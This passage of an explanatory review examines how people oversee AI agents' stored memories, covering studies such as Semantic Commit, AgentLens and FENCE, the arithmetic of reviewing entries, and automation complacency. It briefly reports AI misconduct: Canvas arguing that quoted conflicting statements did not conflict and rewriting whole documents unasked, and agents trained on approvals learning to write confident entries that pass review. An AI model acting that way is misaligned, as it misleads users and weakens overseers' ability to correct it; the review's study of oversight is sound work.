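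Fok and Weld make the related argument that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. An account of how the AI reasoned may not make that possible. In the study of predicted incomes, a chart could show that occupation had a large influence on the prediction, but nobody could use it to find out what the person earned. The Brazil explanation could be used to check the answer because it contained two numbers that anyone could compare. Fok and Weld conclude that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, so they expect the benefits of explanations to remain limited.

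A simple inequality can express the choice about effort. Let *p* be the chance that an entry is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from leaving it in place and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when:

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the entry "Maya is vegetarian" is wrong, a check would reveal the error 90% of the time, and Maya would spend 20 minutes looking for restaurants herself if it weren't corrected. A check then saves her 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. Checking makes sense if a link opens the right message and she can read it in 15 seconds, but not if she has to search three weeks of chats for the reason behind the entry.

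Evidence therefore mainly reduces *c*, while a confidence score changes her estimate of *p*. If the screen showed a 99% chance that the entry was true, a check would be worth only about 11 seconds, and she would skip it. That would be reasonable if the score were accurate, but if the real chance of an error were still 10%, the score would have led her to skip a check worth making.

An easy check helps only if *d* is high. Reading one message about lentils is quick, but it won't reveal the mistake unless the message also mentions Maya's sister. An evidence panel that leaves out opposing observations lets people check an answer easily without finding its mistakes.

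### Which conditions hold for agent memory

The displays that improved judgement in these experiments had certain conditions in their favour. Whether those conditions hold for agent memory depends partly on who is checking:

| Condition | User checking facts about herself | Developer or colleague checking someone else's facts |
|---|---|---|
| The person can recognise the right answer | Usually | Only with good records |
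| Checking takes less effort than finding the answer independently | Often unnecessary, because she already knows | Yes, if the evidence links to the exact passage |
| The sources are accurate and relevant | Her own messages are authentic, but may be out of date or incomplete | The same |
| Confidence is lower for wrong answers | Partly, in the few systems tested | The same |
| Someone asks for a judgement and rewards a careful one | Rarely | During a review or audit |

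A user's biggest advantage is what she already knows about herself. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments could suspect that an answer was wrong without being able to correct it, but Maya can correct the entry about her diet as soon as she sees it. She needs the linked message mainly to find out how the mistake arose and whether it affected other entries. Her knowledge helps less when an entry interprets her behaviour. GUM's proposition that someone is "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" depends on what counts as regularly, and the person may not remember how often it happened.

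The effort of checking an answer matters more for facts that nobody knows by heart. To find out whether Alice was contributing to Project Apollo in September, a colleague might have to read ten months of records. A link to the dated record of her reassignment would reduce this to a few seconds, while a link to a long file would help much less.

Developers can't assume that people will open a link to a source. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened none of the sources in about three-quarters of the cases where Theta supplied some. The evidence for a memory is often a single sentence that can appear directly beneath the entry, so people can read it without opening a link. Maya could check an entry against the words "my sister, who is vegetarian, is coming on Friday" with almost no effort. None of the experiments above compared a visible quotation with a link, so the benefit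 of showing the quotation is an inference from the argument about effort.

In the same experiment, when the model's answer was wrong, people were right 32% of the time with sources alone but 23% with both sources and a generated explanation. PolyMemDB places the model's reasoning chain above the evidence. The researchers did not test reading order, but their result suggests showing the original observations first and keeping the model's reasoning behind a click.

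Confidence scores can help people choose which entries to check, provided that wrong entries tend to get lower scores. Evidence of this from memory systems is limited, and the results are better for BeliefMem than for GUM. A developer could test a system's scores by having users judge a sample of entries as true or false, then measuring how often a true entry scores higher than a false one. If that happens only about half the time, sorting the page by confidence would be no better than sorting it at random.

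## Has showing people an agent's memory been found to improve their oversight?

Few researchers have tested whether showing people an agent's memory helps them oversee the agent. Most have asked whether people liked the display, trusted the agent or felt in control. One of the studies below recorded mistakes that people let through, and another tested whether people could explain what agents had done. None measured whether an agent behaved better after people corrected its memory.

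### What would count as better oversight

A memory display improves oversight if it helps people find more of the false or outdated entries, leave the true ones alone and put accurate entries in place of the false ones, and if the agent then behaves better. A display can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose Maya's agent holds 40 entries, 8 of them wrong, and she checks them either in a plain list or on a screen that highlights suspicious entries:

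| Display | Wrong entries corrected | True entries wrongly changed | Wrong entries afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 4 of 8 | 2 of 32 | 6 |
| Highlighting | 6 of 8 | 8 of 32 | 10 |

The highlighting helps her catch more mistakes, but her memory page ends up with more errors than it had before she started.

Deleting a wrong entry may not be enough either. *StateWise* (2026) reports a test on 150 cases in which researchers changed one record in an agent's memory and nothing else. The wrong record substantially reduced the agent's task success and led to unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm, but the agent then lacked information it needed. If Maya deletes "Maya is vegetarian", her agent will stop ruling out fish restaurants, but it may suggest a steakhouse before Easter. It needs the accurate entry, "Maya eats fish but no meat, until Easter".

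Researchers need to know which entries in an agent's memory are wrong before they can count the errors people find. They can plant errors in an invented memory, but participants then can't check the entries against what they already know. If participants instead check what an agent remembers about their own lives, researchers won't know about the errors that participants overlook. A study could avoid both problems by planting a few false entries in the agent's real memory of each participant, with permission, and then giving the agent tasks in which those entries matter.

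### Updating a memory with Semantic Commit

The closest study, *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested the research tool of the same name, which always requests approval before changing an entry. The tool is designed for cases where someone adds new information and older entries may no longer fit.

Suppose Maya adds that she eats fish. She can choose "Check for Conflicts", which only marks the entries that may need changing, or "Make Change", which also proposes new wording. Direct conflicts appear in red and ambiguous ones in pink. Hovering over an entry shows the model's reason for marking it. Maya can then rewrite, delete or keep each entry, or undo a change. She has to click a button to confirm that she has dealt with each entry. If a change looks likely to affect many entries, the tool first prompts her to explain what she intends.

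Some conflicts are hard to find with a keyword search. In one example, the memory of a financial adviser agent describes a student in South Korea who has just bought cryptocurrency. The tool marks an entry saying that the student likes Warren Buffett's investment strategies, because Buffett avoids cryptocurrencies, which Vaithilingam and colleagues had not known.

Semantic Commit uses a knowledge graph to find conflicts, though the user sees only a list. The system extracts the entities in each entry, links them in a graph and records which entry each one came from. When new information arrives, it ranks the existing entries with a version of PageRank, an algorithm that scores items by their connections. A language model then checks the highest-ranked entries for conflicts with the new information.

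Nine people tried earlier versions in two pilot studies. The first version showed entries as movable cards, but participants preferred a list. They considered a missed conflict catastrophic and a false alarm a minor nuisance they could dismiss at a glance. The coloured cards sometimes drew their attention away from the unmarked ones entirely. The researchers therefore made the tool mark entries much more readily.

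### How many conflicts the tool finds

Vaithilingam and colleagues tested the detection method on four lists of 30 to 65 items: two descriptions of computer games, a set of rules for a coding agent and the financial adviser's memory. They prepared 78 changes, each of which typically conflicted with two to four items. Recall is the share of real conflicts that a system marks, and precision is the share of marked items that are real conflicts. F1 combines the two in one number.

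The researchers compared Semantic Commit with two simpler methods. One gives a language model the whole list and has it classify every item. The other, InkSync, has the model find the conflicts and write the replacement text in one step. The article gives the results as ratios:

| Semantic Commit compared with | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the whole list at once | 1.6 times as high | 1.6 times lower | About the same |
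| InkSync | 2.2 times as high | About the same | 1.6 times as high |

Recall can't exceed 100%, so these ratios mean the whole-list method found at most about 63% of the conflicts on average, and InkSync at most about 45%. Precision can't exceed 100% either, so Semantic Commit's was at most about 63%, and more than a third of the items it marked were false alarms.

The three methods had similar overall accuracy, but overall accuracy is almost meaningless here. A typical change to the financial memory conflicts with 4 of its 30 entries, so a system that never marked any entry would still classify about 87% of the entries correctly.

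The researchers also used these lists to adjust the tool's prompts while building it, so its advantage might be smaller on a memory they hadn't used in development.

### Twelve people and two 30-item lists

In the main study, 12 people each edited one list with Semantic Commit and another with Canvas, a ChatGPT feature for editing documents. One list described a game set on Mars and the other was the financial adviser's memory. Participants had up to 15 minutes per list to add three new pieces of information, one at a time. The researchers told them to change only the items that conflicted with the new information, and varied the order of the tools and lists.

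Canvas often missed the conflicts, and in 18 cases it detected none. Participants accepted the result without further checks in nine of these cases. In the other nine, they found the problem themselves or tried again with a more specific request. Twelve people made three changes each with Canvas, so if each case was a separate change, Canvas missed every conflict in half of the 36 changes, and people accepted a quarter of the 36 without further checks.

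One participant asked Canvas to look for conflicts and, when it found none, quoted two conflicting statements. Canvas replied with a convoluted argument that they didn't conflict. In eight other cases, Canvas replaced or heavily rewrote the whole document, and the researchers had to tell participants to restore an earlier version.

| Measure | Semantic Commit | Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who ran out of time on one of the three changes | 5 | 4 |
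| Average time | 5 min 41 s | 4 min 7 s |
| Edits per task, by the person or the AI | 5.83 | 3.5 |
| Edits per task that the person triggered one at a time | 4 | 0.65 |

The study counted a change as successful if the participant finished it in time. Success rates were similar, at about 86% for Semantic Commit and 89% for Canvas. But a participant who overlooked every conflict could still succeed by this measure, and would probably finish sooner. People did more work on individual entries with Semantic Commit, but the researchers didn't grade the finished lists, so we don't know whether the extra edits made the entries more accurate.

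Participants clearly preferred Semantic Commit. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer Semantic Commit) to 7 (strongly prefer Canvas), they averaged 2.08 for both control and success at identifying conflicts. Nine of the 12 said it was better at finding conflicts. Despite the extra time and clicks, workload questionnaires after each task showed no significant difference in mental demand, effort or frustration. Vaithilingam and colleagues suggest that greater control made up for the work of reviewing each entry. That is plausible, but with 12 people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in workload.

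Half of the participants always began with "Check for Conflicts", and nearly all of them then edited entries one at a time. The researchers conclude that agents should show people what a change would affect before proposing new wording. Maya might agree to a neatly rewritten entry about her diet without noticing that it still recorded her sister's diet as hers. A list of affected entries would at least make her look at each one.

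Some people relied too much on Semantic Commit as well. Eight participants said they would not trust an AI's changes without checking them, but five skipped parts of the list that the tool had not marked, so they would have missed any conflict it had missed there. The article doesn't report how many conflicts remained after people used Semantic Commit, so there is no figure to compare with the 18 cases with Canvas.

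Several other features of the study limit what it can show about agent memory:

- The participants came from two universities and a technology company, and ten of them used generative AI every day.
- Only one of the two lists was an agent's memory, and it described an invented person. Participants had to learn the entries in a few minutes, whereas Maya already knows what she eats.
- The researchers supplied the new information, so participants knew that something in the list might need changing. Someone who opens a memory page on an ordinary day gets no such hint.
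- Nobody used a plain list without AI help. The researchers left this out partly because finding the conflicts for one change by hand could take 10 minutes.
- No agent acted on the finished lists. Vaithilingam and colleagues suggest this as a subject for later studies.

The study provides fair evidence that marking conflicts makes people examine and edit more entries, but much weaker evidence that it leads them to make fewer mistakes.

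### A chatbot with a visible memory graph

Yan, Fischer and Clos built MemoryGraph, which stores a chatbot's memories in a knowledge graph and lets users inspect them. Their pilot study, *Remembering Things Makes Chatbots Sound Smarter, but Less Trustworthy* (ACM *CUI '25*), compared a chatbot with no memory, one with a hidden memory and one with a memory that users could see. Participants rated how likeable, intelligent and safe each chatbot seemed.

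Adding a hidden memory made the ratings less positive than with no memory. When people could also see the memory, the ratings improved. Yan, Fischer and Clos present this as a tentative result that needs more research. Their summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of either effect, so readers can't judge from it how likely the pattern is to be due to chance.

Even a large and certain effect would be a change in people's opinions of the chatbot, not in how well they check it. To test how well people check, researchers could put errors in half of the graphs and see whether people gave the faulty chatbots lower ratings.

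The result has already been reported as firmer than it is. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and state that hidden memory lowered users' assessments and visible memory improved them, but they don't mention that this was a pilot.

### Finding out why an agent did something

Better evidence comes from *AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for studying groups of agents. The paper uses recordings of a simulated town where 25 language-model agents talk, make plans and remember what happens to them. Researchers usually study such a town by replaying it on a map or reading text logs.

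AgentLens draws each agent's day as a coloured line that moves between locations. A language model writes short summaries of what the agent was doing. When a user searches the agents' memories for a word, the tool highlights the moments when each agent formed a memory containing it. Clicking on a moment opens the events behind it, including the language model's prompt and reply. The tool also traces an event back to earlier ones that may have caused it.

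In one example, a user follows the news of a Valentine's Day party through the town. An agent called Sam Moore has a memory of the party, although he never talked to anyone about it. The drawing shows that he was writing a novel in the same room as two agents discussing the party, so he must have overheard them. The user then opens the next step and sees why he didn't join in, as the prompt for that decision mentioned that he hardly knew one of the two. The user now knows what the agent remembers, where the memory came from and what information went into a later decision.

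Fourteen people, most of them university students, answered questions with AgentLens and with a version that offered only a replay and text. For the shorter questions, they were significantly more accurate with AgentLens. They were also faster on every question:

| Subject of the questions | Time saved with AgentLens |
|---|---|
| A single agent | 33% and 50% |
| Contact between agents | 78% and 53% |
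| Causes of an agent's behaviour | 39% and 72% |

Accuracy differed most on the harder question about causes, which six of the 14 participants failed to answer with the replay and text. On a longer task, tracing how a piece of news had spread, nearly everyone considered the text version hopeless, while nine people succeeded with AgentLens. One participant found a fault in the simulation when an agent reacted to something in the next room as though it could see through the wall.

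This is direct evidence that people understand agents better when they can trace memories and events back to their sources. Some of the improvement may have come from the word search and the summaries, which a plain list could also offer. Participants rated the tool's overall usability at 67.5 out of 100, and several felt it required technical knowledge.

The study did not test whether participants could correct the agents' memories. They could read the memories but not change them, and the researchers did not plant false ones for them to find. As with citations, a memory linked to a decision is only a possible cause, because the agent might have made the same decision without it.

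AGDebugger, which Will Epperson and colleagues presented in 2025, does let people intervene. It is for developers whose agents work in teams and send each other messages. A developer can stop the team, go back to an earlier message, edit it and rerun the task from there. An overview shows where the conversation branched. In a study with 14 participants, the researchers described how people steered the agents and found that going back to an earlier message was especially important to them.

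The same approach would make it easier to test changes to the saved prompt behind Maya's restaurant recommendation. But AGDebugger edits the messages in a single task, not memories that last between sessions, so even a successful repair in one conversation leaves a wrong entry in memory for the next.

### Studies that measured something else

*VizCopilot* (2025) presents a tool that groups and visualizes the documents a workplace chatbot uses for its answers, so users can see when the chatbot is using the wrong ones and change the selection. In a user study, the tool helped align the chatbot's context with what people wanted, and they felt more confident and in control. Choosing the right documents is a form of correction, but it is easier than noticing that one remembered sentence about a person is false.

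For *MemoSync* (2026), a paper on the memory of coding agents, researchers first asked 12 programmers to go through the logs, settings and stored memories from a recent project. They asked whether the programmers could tell which memory the agent was acting on, and when they had discovered that a memory in use was wrong or outdated. These questions are close to the criteria for better oversight, though the answers depend on what the programmers noticed and could recall.

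*MemoSync* also describes two versions of a sidebar that displays the agent's memory, one as a summary and the other as a text file. They differ only in how the memory changes. Comparing them could show which way of updating the memory is better, but not whether seeing it helps, because both versions display it.

The table shows what each study measured. It includes TalkTuner, whose 19 users saw a chatbot's guesses about them, and FENCE, a system by Xu and colleagues that keeps chosen kinds of information out of memory.

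| Study | Errors found | Quality of corrections | Agent's later behaviour | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Commit | Cases in which Canvas missed every conflict | Number of edits only | No | Control, success, workload |
| MemoryGraph pilot | No | No | No | Likeability, intelligence, safety |
| AgentLens | Accuracy of answers about agents | No | No | Usefulness, usability |
| AGDebugger | Developers' strategies | Not scored against a comparison tool | Within one task | Value of each feature |
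| VizCopilot | Mismatched context | Context alignment | Not for stored memory | Confidence, control |
| TalkTuner | Some biased replies | No | Replies changed during the chat | Trust, privacy, wish to see the guesses |
| FENCE | No | No | No | Usability, trust, understanding |

Some of the most detailed displays, including MemLens, Memory Sandbox and Wang and Lu's PolyMemDB, have no user study. So there is no evidence on whether PolyMemDB's combination of triples, dated observations, probabilities and original text helps people catch wrong answers, or whether they would do just as well with the original text alone.

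### What teaching software can add

Teaching software has a longer history of showing people what a program has inferred about them. Judy Kay of the University of Sydney calls a user model, the information a program stores about its user, scrutable if the user can find out what it contains and why, and can control it. Her software kept a list of evidence about each aspect of the user and worked out a conclusion from the list when a program needed one. PolyMemDB's lists of observations work in much the same way.

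An open learner model is a tutoring program's model of a student, displayed to that student. Many tutoring programs store a probability that the student has mastered each skill and revise it after every answer. In a common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, *p* is the current probability, *s* is the chance that a student who knows the skill slips up, and *g* is the chance that one who doesn't know it guesses correctly. After a correct answer, the new probability is:

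$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)\,g}$$

If *p* is 0.4, *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.2, a correct answer raises the probability to 0.75. The program then adds a little more because the student may have learned something from the exercise. The student might see the result as a bar about three-quarters full beside "adding fractions".

VlUM, which James Uther and Judy Kay described in 2003, displays user models with hundreds of beliefs by showing the name of every concept on one screen. A concept is green if the program estimates that the student knows it and red if not, and the colour is stronger when the score is further from the dividing line. When the student clicks on a concept, it and related concepts grow and the rest shrink. The student can then read one group closely while still seeing how much of the whole model is red or green.

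A similar display could make a large memory graph easier to search, because every node would have a readable name. The colours would be harder to adapt. In VlUM, they always show whether the student knows a concept, but an agent's memory contains preferences, plans and events, so a red "lentils" might mean that Maya dislikes them or that the system has low confidence in the entry.

Controlled studies of open learner models, which show students a program's assessment of their knowledge, have produced some encouraging results. In 2008 Alice Kerly and Susan Bull compared two versions of a program that showed schoolchildren this assessment beside their own. One version also let the children discuss disagreements with a chatbot. The children's self-assessments became more accurate, especially with the chatbot. In 2017 Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven reported that pupils learned more about solving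 equations when their tutoring program had an open learner model that helped them assess themselves.

These studies tested something close to the reverse of memory oversight. A tutoring program's record of a student's answers can correct her if she wrongly believes that she understands fractions, whereas Maya can correct her agent if it wrongly records that she is vegetarian. A tutoring program can also check a doubtful inference by setting another exercise, while an agent may have no comparable test for most of what it stores. The results do suggest that people can use a display of what a program has inferred about them, at least when the display is part of an activity they return to often.

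The effect of people's corrections is less encouraging. In 2007, Jae-wook Ahn, Peter Brusilovsky and colleagues tested YourNews, a personalised news service that showed people the keywords in their interest profiles and let them add or remove some. People liked having this control and trusted the system more, but their edits could make its recommendations worse. Someone may remove a word that seems irrelevant without knowing that the system uses it to find articles they like.

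Maya can judge whether a plain statement about her diet is true, so she is less likely to do harm by correcting it. An entry such as "prefers short answers" is more like a keyword. She might delete it after one reply that was too brief, then find the next month's replies too long. A study that ended when she deleted the entry would count the deletion as a successful correction.

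## Will people look, and can they keep up as the memory grows?

In most of these studies, people looked at a memory because a researcher showed it to them. At home, Maya would have to know that her agent keeps a memory, find the page and decide it was worth reading.

### What users think their assistant remembers

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, mostly young students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought the memory lasted only for one conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group described something closer to the real system, in which a model picks out and summarises what to keep. The rest said they didn't know how it worked, and one participant, an AI researcher, had never used the feature.

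Someone with the first belief has no reason to look for a memory page, and someone with the second may see no point in deleting anything. Another participant had turned memory on and "never opened the management interface".

People who try to manage an AI's memory often do so without using the page that shows it. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, a 2026 interview study, reports that users of AI companions mostly managed memory by being careful about what they said, though some removed particular conversations.

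As part of their test of FENCE, Xu and colleagues gave 15 people a mock assistant with an ordinary memory page and a piece of information they should not want it to keep. Only three found the page on their own. Seven typed a request to forget into the chat, and two deleted the conversation. All 15 had previously wanted an AI to forget something, so they had more reason than most people to know where the page was.

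This evidence doesn't show how often people open memory pages in everyday use, which companies could measure from their own logs. The interview studies are also small. For *AI Never Forgets* (2026), for example, Chen, Molina and colleagues spoke to 20 ChatGPT users. But most users get little prompting to look. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT memories and found that users had asked for only 4.6% of them, close to the 4% in Dash and colleagues' smaller sample.

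### Eighteen people and 215 inferences

People can be interested in what they find. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) presents the Reflective Layer, a tool that reads someone's exported ChatGPT history and uses a method adapted from GUM to infer things about them. ChatGPT had not necessarily stored these inferences. The tool links each one to the messages behind it and displays them as a graph, a dashboard sorted by category and a list with the most sensitive first.

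Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored their own results for about 15 minutes. Each then rated about six inferences that stood out to them and six that the tool scored as highly sensitive. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they reported much more interest (4.3) than upset (1.7). One participant said the tool revealed patterns that were hard to see in the chat logs, and compared it to a journal.

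Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Of the 215 inferences, 22 were both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 were accurate but uncomfortable. One inaccurate inference came from a job description that a participant had pasted into a chat, which the tool took to be about the participant. Another presented a single request as a habit, and the participant wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time."

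People might therefore open a memory page once out of curiosity. The study can't show whether they would come back, because participants received $20 for a single session of about 90 minutes.

### The arithmetic of review

Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, were neutral about 7%, and considered the remaining 16% or so inaccurate. These figures are only a rough guide to the accuracy of stored memories, because neither the participants nor the tool picked inferences at random. Other figures vary widely. About 9% of the ChatGPT entries in Dash and colleagues' audit had weak or no support, and users rejected 28% of the candidate memories in ConMem's data.

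Suppose 10% of new entries are wrong. A reviewer spends 15 seconds on each entry and notices 60% of the wrong ones. If an agent adds *a* entries a day, *t* is the time per entry, *e* the share that are wrong and *d* the share of wrong entries that the reviewer notices, then:

$$\text{daily reading time} = a\,t \qquad\qquad \text{errors missed per day} = a\,e\,(1-d)$$

The table applies this to three invented cases. The second resembles an example in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), where a "secretary agent" handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group.

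| | Maya's assistant | Secretary agent | A company's team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entries per day | 5 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Reading time per day | 1 min 15 s | 1 h 15 min | 8 h 20 min |
| Wrong entries per day | 0.5 | 30 | 200 |
| Errors noticed | 0.3 | 18 | 120 |
| Errors missed | 0.2 | 12 | 80 |

Maya could manage this, although she would miss about 73 errors a year. A person checking the team of agents alone could not do much else.

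These figures cover only new entries, but old entries can become outdated. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions described memories that stayed active for too long, including one of a cold from weeks earlier. One participant thought a week was long enough to remember a passing mood. In another participant's role-play, a character's grades improved over about two years of the story, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student.

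To catch changes like these, Maya would have to reread old entries. After twelve 30-day months, her assistant would have 1,800 entries, which would take 7.5 hours to read. Rereading everything at the end of each month would take about 49 hours over the first year, compared with 7.5 hours for reading only the new entries.

### Why attention falls when errors are rare

On average, a reviewer spends *t*/(*e* × *d*) to find each error, or about 4 minutes with the figures above. If the agent improved until only 1% of its entries were wrong, finding one error would take about 42 minutes, even if the reviewer stayed just as alert.

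Reviewers probably wouldn't stay as alert. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it usually works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on this and related problems. The paper starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. People get less practice and lose track of what the system is doing, yet the failures left for them are the unusual ones. Baum and colleagues add that anomalies start to look familiar over time.

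The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, so Maya would be checking entries while trying to book a table. People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

Maya may also change some true entries by mistake. If *f* is the share of true entries she changes, say 2%, her review reduces the number of errors only when:

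$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f$$

If she notices 60% of the wrong entries, a full review helps only when more than about 3% of the entries are wrong. If her attention slips and she notices only 30%, that threshold rises to about 6%. If 10 of 1,000 entries are wrong, even the more attentive review would fix 6 errors and introduce about 20. A highly accurate memory therefore needs a more selective check than reading every entry.

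### Choosing which entries to check

Each way of reducing the work leaves some errors out of view:

| Method | What the person sees | What it could miss in Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by conflict | Entries that contradict each other | "Maya is vegetarian", until she mentions fish |
| Ranking by effect | Entries behind frequent or costly actions | A wrong allergy entry that the agent hasn't used yet |
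| Random sampling | A few entries picked by chance | Most individual errors |
| Approval before storage | Each new entry | An entry that goes out of date after Easter |
| Review at the time of use | Entries the agent is about to act on | A relevant entry that the search didn't find |
| Standing rules | Cases that the rules pass to a person | Anything the rules didn't anticipate |

Semantic Commit's alerts are an example of ranking by conflict. This kind of ranking can miss false entries planted by outsiders, which can look like ordinary memories and may not conflict with anything.

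Ranking by effect works well when one entry could cause serious harm, but not when the harm builds up slowly. In Baum and colleagues' example, the secretary agent has a reasonable cause for each meeting it turns down, such as a full slot. But over a week, it mostly turns away students who want supervision, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. No single refusal would rank highly, so the research leader would need to see the week's refusals together.

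Random sampling is the best way to estimate how accurate the whole memory is. If Maya checks 100 entries at random and finds 10 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 6% and 17%. But if the memory has 1,800 entries, her sample has only a 1 in 18 chance of including any particular one, so sampling is a poor way to find a single dangerous mistake.

Developers can also measure how well the reviewer is paying attention by planting known errors and checking whether people catch them, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Suppose a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted errors along with 12 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to spot, there were about 20 real errors, and about 8 remain. The planted entries must stay out of the agent's reach, or it may act on them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge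 performance.

Zhang and colleagues propose holding each new memory in a "pending" state until the user approves, edits or rejects it. Maya would see the entry while she still remembered what she had meant. One of their participants wanted a similar warning whenever an update replaced an old memory. But since a system creates nearly all entries unprompted, users could get approval requests several times a day.

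Showing the day's entries together would interrupt Maya less, but the screen would still need to display their exact wording. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in its details. Maya could approve "Update food preferences" without learning that the update records her as a vegetarian.

If people review memories when the agent uses them, the amount of reviewing depends on how often the agent acts rather than how much it remembers. On 28 March the agent could mention that it was leaving out steakhouses because Maya was vegetarian, and she could correct it immediately. This wouldn't work if a secretary agent asked about every message. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends choosing when a human should decide based on how risky, reversible and sensitive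 the action is. An agent could therefore draft a reply without asking but check before sending confidential work to a journalist.

### Standing rules in FENCE

Standing rules let people make a decision once and have the system apply it to later cases. FENCE, which Xu and colleagues described in October 2026, uses such rules to keep chosen kinds of information out of memory.

The researchers surveyed 146 adults in the United States about what they want an AI to forget. Respondents described 179 incidents, and the researchers sorted the information into 15 categories. These include categories familiar from privacy law, such as health and finances, and less familiar ones, such as negative self-image and tense relationships with friends or colleagues.

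FENCE protects all 15 categories unless the user turns some off. When a message matches a protected category, the assistant can still use it in the current conversation, but the whole conversation stays out of memory. By default, the conversation also disappears after 24 hours. The user can keep it visible or make it available to memory again.

In the user study, the same 15 people tried a version with FENCE and one with only an ordinary memory page, in varying order. Each version used the same fictional scenario, based on something the participant had once wanted an AI to forget. Participants then rated both versions:

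| Measure | Median with memory page only | Median with FENCE | People who rated FENCE better / the same / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of what the memory does | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 2 / 1 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 2 / 3 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10 / 3 / 2 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 7 / 6 / 2 |

The first three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference in effort was not. In interviews, participants liked not having to clean up afterwards, though they now had to think about which categories to protect and when to make exceptions. The ratings come from one session of about an hour, so they can't show whether people would keep their rules up to date.

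A rule also works only if the system recognises when it applies. Xu and colleagues tested four language models on 1,300 messages, asking whether each message matched each of the 15 categories. Qwen3.5-9B, the model FENCE runs, found 82% of the matches the researchers had marked, and 68% of the matches it reported were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, and 66% of its reported matches were correct.

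False alarms would probably make up a larger share of reported matches in everyday use. About 1 in 10 of the test decisions was a true match. If only 1 in 100 were, and Qwen made mistakes at the same rates, only about 16% of the matches it reported would be correct. Since one match excludes a whole conversation, the agent could lose a lot of useful information.

Even a correct match can exclude something the user wants remembered. One participant pointed out that a writer might want the AI to remember a fictional character's traumatic past. The same participant had chats containing months of unrelated material and didn't want one sensitive remark to exclude all of it.

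FENCE's rules also don't check whether a memory is true. For that, Maya might want a rule that the agent must ask before turning one remark about food into a lasting preference. The study didn't test such rules.

### Can people keep overseeing agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that good oversight requires. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

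They say this could get worse if developers train agents on people's approvals, because tired people tend to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. Training could then favour confident summaries over ones that prompt people to check them. An agent trained this way might learn to write "Maya is vegetarian" instead of "Maya may be avoiding meat until Easter", because the shorter entry gets approved faster.

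They propose supporting the overseer. For example, an interface could have people record their own view before they see the agent's, and an employer could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI.

Baum and colleagues would move more of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. Before it starts, a person sets out its purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person looks for patterns in what it did and revises these instructions. The research leader might discover the refused students this way and tell the agent to prioritise supervision.

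The two papers agree that people can't approve an agent's every step indefinitely, but they differ in how much they expect from a person while the agent is running. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to assess a flexible agent's work as it runs, because developers can't foresee every failure and checking only the outputs misses some errors. Baum and colleagues argue that close supervision defeats the purpose of using an agent, so a person should step in mainly when the agreed conditions require it.

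The volume of entries supports Baum and colleagues' argument, since one person can't carefully read 2,000 new entries every day, even with breaks and better screens. But their approach also depends on human attention. Maya, for example, can't write a useful rule about temporary diets if she has never noticed that her agent records them as permanent. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would fail if people had to inspect and revise the rules without support, and that a tidy set of rules and records can give an illusion of control.

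Some people expect the problem to fade as users adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. Others expect better-aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that flexible agents will still fail sometimes.

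The Singapore Consensus suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That could keep the workload manageable, but routine approvals can't establish that reliability, since an inattentive reviewer approves wrong entries too. Checking random entries against the original messages would be better evidence.

Neither side has tested its proposals on agent memory. Mitchell and colleagues draw heavily on research into other kinds of automation, and Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on AI oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

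### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as defined in Article 6. These include many systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An assistant that remembers Maya's diet and books restaurants would not normally be one of them.

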